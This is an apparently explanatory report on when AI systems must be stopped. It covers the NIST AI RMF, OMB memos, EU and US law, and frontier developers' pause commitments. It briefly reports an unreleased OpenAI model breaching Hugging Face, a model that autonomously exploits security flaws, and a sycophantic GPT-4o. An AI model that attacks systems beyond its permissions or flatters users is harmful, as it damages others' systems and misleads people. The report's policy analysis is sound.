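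In December 2024 the BBC complained to Apple about an iPhone feature that used AI to summarize notifications. The feature had condensed BBC news alerts into a false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering a health-insurance executive, had shot himself. Apple first planned to label the summaries more clearly. In January 2025, about five weeks after the complaint, it suspended them for news and entertainment apps but left them on for other apps. Apple thus disengaged the system, in the sense used in MANAGE 2.4, only for the use where errors did the most damage. It brought the news summaries back later that year as an option with a warning about accuracy.

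New York City took much longer to act on its MyCity chatbot, which answered business owners' questions about local rules. In March 2024, five months after its launch, journalists found that it was telling employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal. The city added warnings but kept the chatbot running. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would end it, calling it unusable and citing its cost. The chatbot had been failing at its purpose for at least 22 months, so the decision under MANAGE 1.1 was long overdue. Mamdani probably found it easier to say that the chatbot didn't work because he had not launched it.

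Neither Apple nor the city appears to have said that it used the AI RMF to make its decision.

### What the public record leaves out

Organizations rarely announce that they have dropped a system the public didn't know about. Amazon's hiring tool became known only because people familiar with it spoke to a reporter, more than a year after the team had disbanded. In January 2025 journalists used freedom of information requests, which private companies don't have to answer, to find out that Britain's welfare department had dropped at least half a dozen AI prototypes.

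Uneven publicity can make outside pressure look more important than it is. Suppose organizations cancel 100 systems, 80 after internal tests and 20 because of outside pressure. If the public hears about 5 percent of the internal cancellations and 90 percent of those caused by outside pressure, the record will contain 4 internal cancellations and 18 that followed outside pressure. Outside pressure will seem to explain 82 percent of cancellations, although the true figure is 20 percent. Nobody knows the real proportions, and researchers cannot work them out from the published cases. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that pressure from shareholders or financial forecasts may have influenced decisions without appearing in public sources.

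A withdrawal may also be less complete than it looks. Johnson and colleagues count a product as abandoned if at least one customer has dropped it. They include PredPol, a predictive policing program, because Los Angeles stopped using it, although dozens of other US cities had contracts with the company. The company later renamed itself Geolitica and replaced its slogan, "The Predictive Policing Company", with one about "community policing". In 2023 another police-technology company, SoundThinking, acquired some of its intellectual property and maintained versions of the software. In the Netherlands, a later law lets public bodies pool data to investigate fraud and other crime, and critics called it "Super SyRI".

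Withdrawing a system may not help the people it has already harmed. In most of the cases that Johnson and colleagues studied, organizations that stopped using an algorithm did not revisit its past decisions. The exam boards that replaced students' A-level grades in 2020 were an exception. A rejected job applicant would usually stay rejected, even if the employer later concluded that the screening software was faulty.

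Finally, some organizations may have been wrong to withdraw their systems. Zillow was probably right to stop, since Opendoor, a rival that kept buying homes, lost about $1.4 billion in 2022 as the housing market cooled. Boston's decision to abandon its new school bus routes is harder to judge. The city had used an algorithm to distribute pick-up times more fairly between communities, an aim that the American Civil Liberties Union reportedly called admirable. But officials had not consulted parents at the outset, and they dropped the plan after protests about the disruption. The protests showed that many families would have been worse off, but not whether the new routes would have been worse overall. Families who stood to gain had less reason to protest, and the city withdrew the plan before anyone could observe how they fared under it.

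## When the law requires an AI system to be stopped

The AI RMF is voluntary, so a duty to stop has to come from elsewhere, such as a statute, a regulator's order or, for US federal agencies, an instruction from the White House. The Dutch government could not lawfully keep using SyRI after the court's ruling, whereas Zillow was free to continue buying homes in 2021.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, has issued two such instructions. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, applied to AI that affected people's rights or safety. By December 1, 2024, agencies had to adopt minimum practices for each such use or stop using the AI until they did. The memo mentions the AI RMF only as a source of extra practices that agencies could add.

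On April 3, 2025, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, replaced the earlier memo and gave agencies another 365 days. A system that missed the original deadline could therefore have kept running until April 2026, 16 months after that deadline, if OMB had granted it an extension in the meantime. Agencies were still applying M-25-21 in August 2026, and OMB does not appear to have replaced it since.

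### High-impact AI and the minimum practices

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
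- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including high-value property and classified information

OMB also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact if the output is a principal basis for a decision. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and hiring federal employees.

An agency that uses high-impact AI has to follow seven minimum practices:

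1. Test the AI before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks.
2. Complete an impact assessment.
3. Monitor the AI for poor performance and harmful effects.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

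If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. The use also cannot proceed until someone signs the impact assessment to accept the risk. A reviewer who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment first, but the signer can go ahead despite the comments. M-25-21 places risk acceptance with officials at the "lowest appropriate level", whereas GOVERN 2.3 in the AI RMF gives responsibility to executives. A junior official may know the system better but will find it harder to refuse a project that the head of the agency wants.

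The two memos share most of their practices. They differ more in how an agency can avoid stopping:

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the deadline | OMB could grant one, for up to a year | None |
| Waiver of a practice | The agency's chief AI officer | The agency's chief AI officer |
| Decision that a presumed use is not covered | The chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment; OMB must hear within 30 days | An agency official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing; OMB sees it on request |
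| Weighing benefits against risks | Agencies should not use AI whose benefits do not "meaningfully outweigh" its risks | An official signs to accept the risk |
| Risk that stays too high | Agencies must stop as soon as practicable if mitigation does not reduce it enough | Agencies must stop if proper mitigation is not possible |

M-24-10's rule on risk came close to making the cessation provision a duty. The newer wording in M-25-21 leaves more room for delay, because an agency can argue that proper mitigation is possible even if it has not yet worked. M-25-21 does require a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that performs below an appropriate level, but the agency also decides what level is appropriate.

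### Waivers and exemptions

A chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. If an agency's software detects wildfire smoke and alerts fire crews, for example, having an official review every alert first would delay the crews, so waiving that review would be reasonable. An agency that is merely behind schedule has a weaker case, because the safety test concerns the harm from following the practice, not the harm from switching the system off.

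The chief AI officer cannot delegate the power to grant waivers, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. Agencies can set stricter rules. The National Law Review reports that the National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances".

Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer has certified them, people can opt out when possible, and the agency still follows the practices where practicable. M-25-21 does not define "limited", so an agency could call a year-long trial in several cities a pilot. The minimum practices also do not apply to intelligence agencies or to AI in national security systems. The Defense Department has to follow them for its other systems. It does not have to publish an inventory of its AI uses, but OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency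 Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires it to publish summaries of its waivers.

### When AI is a principal basis for a decision

Most disputes about M-25-21 concern the words "principal basis". On August 27, 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised other agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, even though OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports OPM's reasoning that if an official independently reviews the data behind the AI's output, evaluates its logic and then adopts it, the official's review justifies the decision.

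Suppose 500 people apply for a job and software scores them. An official reads the 20 highest-scoring applications and chooses one. The official may have independent reasons for choosing among those 20, but nobody has read the other 480, so the score is the only basis for rejecting them. By OPM's reasoning, this use should be high-impact. The exemption fits better if the official reads all 500 applications and uses the software's summaries as a check.

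Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without being the principal basis for it. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden administration's policies on government AI, proposes asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. This test would be easier to apply because an agency would not need to estimate how much each factor influenced an official. But it would also cover tools that hardly need an appeals process, such as a search tool that finds an applicant's file. A workable compromise would be to cover any tool that ranks, scores or recommends people.

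OPM fairly points out that some agencies had treated every use of AI in hiring as high-impact. But the label doesn't prohibit a use, as OPM also reminds agencies. Applying it too broadly leads to some unnecessary testing and paperwork, while an agency that applies it too narrowly may never find out that its tool rejects good applicants.

### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had a growing number of systems to check. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, counted 1,110 uses of AI at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 571 in 2023. It came out before the deadline, so it could not assess compliance. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counted 3,611 uses at 56 agencies in the 2025 inventory. Of these, 445 were high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). FedScoop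 reports that agencies decided another 110 uses were not high-impact, although OMB presumed they were.

For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done by April 3, 2026, and checked their inventories. The responses varied widely:

| Agency | What it reported or changed |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the risk management fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
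| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short; listed one high-impact use |
| NASA | Said it had removed uses that fell short; its one high-impact use still lacked an independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; gave no information about appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Removed the high-impact label from a records system; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
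| Energy | Removed the high-impact label from both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Posted no updated inventory and did not reply |

M-25-21 has no extensions, so NASA and the EPA should have stopped using their noncompliant systems unless they had waivers. The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, is among the agencies without an update. Removing a label may be legitimate, however. The Energy Department's two uses were Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory, and an office assistant may well not be a principal basis for any important decision.

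Agencies made little use of waivers. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department had waived independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department had also classified the tool as not high-impact, which would make the waiver unnecessary. Agencies could more easily avoid most of the practices at once by reclassifying a tool as not high-impact or returning it to pilot status.

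The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used both methods when it updated its inventory in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes several changes:

- Customs and Border Protection decided that an identity-checking tool for travelers was not high-impact. It deleted the risk information it had previously published and gave no justification, although M-25-21 calls for a public summary of each such decision.
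- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a tool for capturing license plates back to pilot status. It had been in operation since September 2025.
- ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which had rated noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. It had used the score since February 2019.
- ICE also retired software for screening resumes, which it had labeled high-impact and first deployed in January 2026.

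The deadline may have led to these retirements, but the inventory does not establish this. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, guessed that the Hurricane Score had not helped ICE as the agency intended. If she is right, ICE's decision to retire it resembles one under MANAGE 1.1, made more than seven years after the system went into use.

No public figure shows how many systems agencies stopped because of M-25-21. Agencies retired about 9 percent of the uses in the 2025 inventory, or roughly 325, but this includes systems that they replaced or no longer needed. OMB's reporting form has an entry for retired systems but no field for the reason. An agency can also drop a system from its inventory after listing it as retired once. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* adds that agencies report their own uses and that some offices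 are unsure what to include.

A form that asked for the reason and date of each retirement would make the results much easier to judge, but it would not solve the enforcement problem. M-25-21 provides for periodic accountability reviews by OMB but specifies no penalty for an agency that keeps using a noncompliant system. M-24-10 stated that it created no rights for the public, so anyone harmed by such a system would probably have had to rely on another law.

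### Missing safeguards and unacceptable risk

M-25-21 requires a stop when a minimum practice isn't followed, whatever the level of risk, while the AI RMF's cessation provision depends on the risk itself. The two overlap because M-25-21 also requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI when they can't properly mitigate its risks, but each would require stopping some systems that the other would not.

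Suppose a VA hospital uses software that helps radiologists find breast cancer. The software did well in tests before deployment, and it finds 2 more cancers per 1,000 scans than the radiologists find alone. On April 3, the hospital discovers that nobody outside the development team has reviewed the impact assessment. Under M-25-21, it must stop using the software. If the review takes two months and the hospital does 3,000 scans a month, radiologists will miss about 12 cancers that the software would have found. Section 1.2.3 would not require this stop, because the risk is not unacceptable and returning to the old method is more dangerous.

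Suppose a national park offers a chatbot that recommends hiking routes. The park classifies it as not high-impact because hikers decide where to go. After a heavy snowfall, the chatbot keeps sending hikers across an avalanche-prone slope, and two of them die. The cessation provision applies because severe harm is occurring and the fault has not been fixed. The minimum practices do not apply unless the park changes its classification, so under M-25-21 the park has no deadline to meet and no missing safeguard to act on.

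A rule about safeguards is easier to check than a rule about acceptable risk, because an inspector can quickly confirm whether an independent review exists, while experts may disagree about whether a risk is acceptable. But an agency can follow every required practice and still have a system that does harm. M-24-10 therefore required agencies to stop using a system if they had not followed the practices, or if they had followed them and the risk remained too high.

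### Duties to withdraw or suspend in the European Union

The EU's AI Act also uses both kinds of rule but applies them to different companies. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or act as safety components in regulated products.

Article 20 applies to providers, which are mainly the companies that develop a system and put it on the market. A provider with reason to think that its high-risk system doesn't conform to the act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers, while a recall also covers customers who already have it. A provider that can correct the system quickly may not have to take it off the market.

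Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use a system, to suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under EU product rules, the risk must exceed what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose. This requirement is closer to NIST's cessation provision, but it is mandatory, and deployers cannot set the limit by choosing their own risk tolerance.

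For example, Article 20 applies if the maker of a hiring tool learns that it never completed the required technical documentation, even if the tool works well. Article 26 may require an employer to stop using even a fully documented tool if the employer notices that it rejects nearly every applicant with a gap in employment, including people who took parental leave.

Neither duty applies yet. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The act's bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025.

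### Orders from the Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can seek an order against a company that deceives consumers or treats them unfairly, even if no law mentions AI. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to identify suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers.

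A settlement announced in December 2023 bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It also required the company to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms it had developed from them. If Rite Aid later uses another automated biometric security system, it must stop using that system if it can't control the risks to consumers. The settlement binds Rite Aid to a version of the cessation provision, but only for one kind of technology and only after years of harm.

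The FTC has also ordered companies to delete models because of how they obtained the data. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts and used customers' photos to develop facial recognition. In 2021 the FTC ordered it to delete the resulting models and algorithms. The order did not depend on whether the models worked or were dangerous. Deletion takes away what a company gained from misusing the data, whereas a temporary halt would let it use the same model again later.

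An agency can later lift such an order. In December 2025, the FTC set aside a 2024 order that had barred Rytr, a maker of AI writing software, from offering a service that generated customer reviews.

### State laws

Some states give companies a legal reason to follow NIST's guidance without requiring it. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, protects a company from liability if the company discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework. A company that kept running a system despite severe harm would have trouble arguing that it had complied, but a court would have to decide how much weight to give one ignored recommendation.

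Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, offered a similar defense to companies that followed the AI RMF and corrected their violations. Lawmakers postponed the act before it took effect and then considered proposals to replace it, so the original defense may no longer be available.

Laws on the most capable models mostly regulate what developers disclose. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The governor negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's law. The final version takes effect on January 1, 2027, and appears to leave out the ban.

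California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not set a risk level above which developers must withhold a model. Releasing a dangerous model could therefore break state law and bring this penalty if the developer's framework promised to withhold it, but would not bring this penalty if the framework made no such promise.

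## Frontier developers' conditional pause commitments

California can penalize a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, so what the developer promises in it matters. Several frontier developers have published conditional pause commitments, which say that they will halt development or deployment if certain conditions are met. Outsiders can check such a commitment only if it specifies what triggers the pause, what the developer will then do, and under what condition work can resume, and a promise to "slow down if necessary" specifies none of these.

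The action can take several forms. Suppose a company is training a model that turns out to be very good at breaking into computer networks:

- **Pausing training** keeps the model from becoming more capable. Earlier versions still exist, and staff can keep using them.
- **Withholding release** keeps the model from customers. Staff and internal AI agents can still use it, and a thief could still steal it.
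- **Restricting access** lets selected customers, such as security firms, use the model while the company refuses everyone else.

Each form of pause leaves some dangers in place. The OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face was unreleased, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so keeping it from customers did not prevent the attack. Pausing training of a company's next model does not address the dangers of the model it already sells.

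### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to voluntary commitments on severe risks. The signatories, listed in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. More organizations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*.

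Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, explaining which risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below its thresholds, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, welcomed the promise to halt.

The Seoul wording is close to NIST's cessation provision. It covers both development and deployment, and it makes no exception for companies whose competitors continue. Both have the same weakness, which is that each company sets its own thresholds. The Seoul wording's main advantage is that named companies promised to follow it, while NIST's provision is only a recommendation.

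### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. Until February 2026, the policy included a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The May 2025 version let Anthropic deploy or store a model only if the model was far enough from the company's capability thresholds, or if Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place and checked that the model needed nothing stronger.

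Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, and the latest version found is 3.4, effective July 8. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that the company cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

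The difference is large for some risks. For models that could help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that neither use nor theft of the model would make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It expects this to require security that can resist very capable attackers. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as those it already applies to less dangerous models.

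Anthropic still commits to delaying development and deployment in some cases, but only for models it calls "highly capable". These are models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that seem to have doubled the rate of AI progress. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon but could not automate AI research would not trigger this commitment.

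Even for a highly capable model, the commitment depends on Anthropic's rivals:

| Situation | Has Anthropic committed to delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence shows that no rival will soon have such a model. | Yes, until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. |
| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures. | Yes, until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs. |
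| A rival is close behind and has weak safety measures. | No |
| Anthropic cannot tell how close or how careful its rivals are. | No |

The third and fourth rows may be the most dangerous situations, because developers in a close race have the least time for testing. They may also be the most likely, because rivals keep their progress secret and Anthropic will seldom have "clear evidence" about them, without which the commitment doesn't apply. This condition reverses the burden of proof in NIST's MEASURE 2.6, where the team has to demonstrate safety before deployment.

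Anthropic can still choose to pause in these cases, and says it would "strongly consider" doing so. When it published version 3.1 in April, Anthropic said this clarified a freedom it already had. But any company can pause without a policy, so the statement adds little for outsiders to check.

The policy is stricter about explaining a decision to continue. Every three to six months, Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report that sets out the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If the case for continuing relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must approve it too. Anthropic must also describe what it knows about its competitors and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

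Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. The trust can also request a review at other times. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. The board could therefore approve a model before they finish. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier and may later require this.

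GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by an AI governance research organization, concludes that it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain a promise it would not follow in practice. That is reasonable, but the old promise also gave employees and journalists something to hold Anthropic to. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, points out that earlier versions already warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones; the new policy therefore made this exception the general rule.

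### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Models at the High level need adequate safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development. For Critical models, OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

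OpenAI first applied the higher level, Critical, on September 1, 2026, to a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later but limited access to its full hacking abilities. Reaching the Critical level therefore did not rule out a release, and OpenAI itself judged whether the new safeguards were good enough.

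The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, find that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's, because OpenAI must justify lowering its requirements, whereas Anthropic does not have to delay unless it has evidence about its rivals.

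OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, but it does not appear to have published the new version by early December. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing costs. A rival that skips such monitoring could spend the money on training instead, which is one reason developers want common rules.

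Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, whose last publicly known substantial revision was in September 2025, uses Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. When a model reaches one of these levels, an internal governance body must approve a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before external release. An earlier version listed pausing further development as a possible response and included a caveat that Google's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

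Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 separates release from development more clearly. If a model would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, Meta classifies its risk as high and does not release it. If the model would "uniquely enable" such an attack, Meta classifies the risk as critical and stops development. This critical threshold also depends on rivals, since a model may not be unique if another developer already offers the same ability. Meta seems to have updated its framework in April 2026, when it released its Muse Spark model, so these terms may have changed.

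### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks that could affect society as a whole. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

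Under Measure 4.2 of that chapter, a developer may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, the developer has to reduce them before it proceeds. This can mean keeping the model off the market, restricting its use, withdrawing it or recalling it. The developer then adds safeguards and assesses the risks again.

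As with the Seoul commitments, the developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. But the European Commission's AI Office can ask for evidence, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the underlying law. Measure 4.2 does not appear to let a developer justify an unacceptable risk by pointing to a rival's carelessness.

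### How the commitments compare with the AI RMF

| | AI RMF, section 1.2.3 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | EU Code, Measure 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Unacceptable negative risk | A model that could automate AI research, plus evidence about rivals | High or Critical capability without adequate safeguards | A Critical Capability Level without an adequate safety case | High or critical risk that remains after mitigation | Systemic risk that is not acceptable |
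| **What stops** | Development and deployment | Development and deployment, as needed | Release at High; development too at Critical | External release; possibly development | Release at high; development too at critical | Development, sale or use, as needed |
| **Who decides** | The organization | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can overrule | Internal governance bodies | Senior leaders | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision |
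| **Outside check** | None required | Required in limited cases | Optional | Optional | Optional | AI Office, and outside evaluators in many cases |
| **Condition for resuming** | The organization can sufficiently manage the risk | Risk contained, rivals' standard met, or lead lost | Adequate safeguards | Approved safety case | Risk reduced to a lower level | Risk acceptable after a new assessment |
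| **Dependence on rivals** | None | Decides whether the commitment applies | Can lower safeguards under strict conditions | May affect which measures Google adopts | May affect whether a risk counts as critical | None apparent |
| **Legal force** | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary to sign, but the underlying duties are binding |

California's SB 53 legally requires the four companies to follow frameworks, which makes "voluntary" only partly accurate, but those frameworks may not be the documents in the table. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, so breaking a promise in the RSP would not necessarily violate California law. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that companies can write one document for regulators and another that reflects what they really intend.

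The companies' triggers are more specific than NIST's but cover fewer risks. Evaluators can test whether a model finds security flaws, but they cannot test for "unacceptable negative risk" in general. None of these commitments would have required a halt to the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, for example, because flattery is not among the catastrophic risks they cover.

### The argument for depending on rivals

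Under NIST's framework, work on an AI system should cease if its risk is unacceptable, with no exception for cases where another company is building the same thing. Anthropic departs from this approach, and its argument for doing so has three premises.

**A pause by one developer may leave the total risk unchanged.** If several models can help criminals with a cyberattack, withdrawing one may only send the criminals to another. Anthropic therefore argues in the introduction to its RSP that society should care about the combined risk from all developers.

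This works for misuse only if the other models are equally capable and equally easy to misuse, and it works badly for accidents. If each of three developers has an independent 1 percent chance per year of losing control of a dangerous model, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 percent. If one developer pauses, the chance falls to about 2 percent, which is a reduction of about a third.

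Anthropic warns that if one developer paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead, and those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this had not yet happened when it wrote its policy.

Whether this happens depends on who is in second place and how long the pause lasts. If the closest rival is about as careful, little changes. A developer that refuses to pause also puts pressure on everyone else, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Every developer can also justify continuing on the premise that it is the most careful. If five companies each believe this, all five will continue, and at least four of them will be wrong.

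A company that falls behind the frontier may lose the ability to study the most advanced models and to influence how other companies behave. Amodei (2026) calls this influence a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When new employees choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do this.

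Amodei accepts that this still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, and Mowshowitz makes the same point against him. Evaluators such as METR also influence developers without training frontier models. The premise is a stronger argument against a long pause in training than against withholding a release, because a developer that withholds a model can still study it, although it loses revenue and has to guard against accidents and theft.

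Despite these objections, a developer that pauses alone might leave the world worse off, for example by losing its best researchers to a reckless rival during a year-long pause. This is a reason to doubt that pausing would help, but it doesn't show that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic recognizes this distinction when it promises to say if its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even where they add little to the risk from other developers.

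A developer could also try to justify continuing by citing NIST's own text, which says work should cease "in a safe manner". A pause that puts a more dangerous company in the lead might not be safe. Similarly, the water company could keep its software running because manual control was more likely to poison the town. But the water company knows what will happen if it disconnects the software, whereas a developer has to guess what its rivals will do and profits from guessing that they are dangerous.

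### When a mutual pause holds

A pause that includes every developer avoids most of these problems, but each developer has to believe that the others will pause too. Take two developers with equally capable models. These figures are invented:

- Each developer that continues adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost each company $300 billion. The expected cost to each company is therefore $6 billion per developer that continues.
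- If only one continues, it gains $4 billion from its lead, and the one that paused loses $10 billion in business.
- If both continue, neither gains a lead.

The table gives each company's expected result in billions of dollars.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −16, B: −2 |
| **A continues** | A: −2, B: −16 | A: −12, B: −12 |

If A knows that B will pause, A does better by pausing as well, since 0 is better than −2. If A knows that B will continue, A does better by continuing, since −12 is better than −16. Both outcomes are stable, although both companies prefer the mutual pause. Which one they reach depends on trust. If *p* is the probability that B really pauses, A should pause when:

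−16(1 − *p*) > −2*p* − 12(1 − *p*)

This holds when *p* is more than two-thirds. At 50 percent, A would continue, even though it wants a mutual pause and B may want one too. If outside evaluators could raise A's confidence to 90 percent, A would pause. A pause is harder to reach with more developers. If A has five rivals, each 90 percent likely to keep its word, the chance that all five do is only 59 percent.

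Trust isn't enough if a lead is worth more. If a company that continues alone gains $10 billion, its result is +4 instead of −2, so it does better by cheating whatever the other company does. The mutual pause then needs a way to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose that when evaluators detect a cheater, the other company resumes work at once and both end up with −12. If *d* is the chance of detection, the expected result of cheating is:

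4(1 − *d*) − 12*d* = 4 − 16*d*

Cheating is no longer worthwhile once *d* exceeds 25 percent. The evaluators can miss some violations, but they have to catch the rest before the cheater gains a useful head start, so reading about a violation in a published report six months later would be too late.

The companies' own losses understate what is at stake, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. If the expected cost to each company were only $1 billion per developer that continues, both would continue, and a mutual pause would save each just $2 billion, though the rest of society might lose far more. Verification alone cannot solve this problem, which is a reason for a legal duty to pause.

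### Attempts at coordination

OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes reducing this uncertainty by having each frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states such as China.

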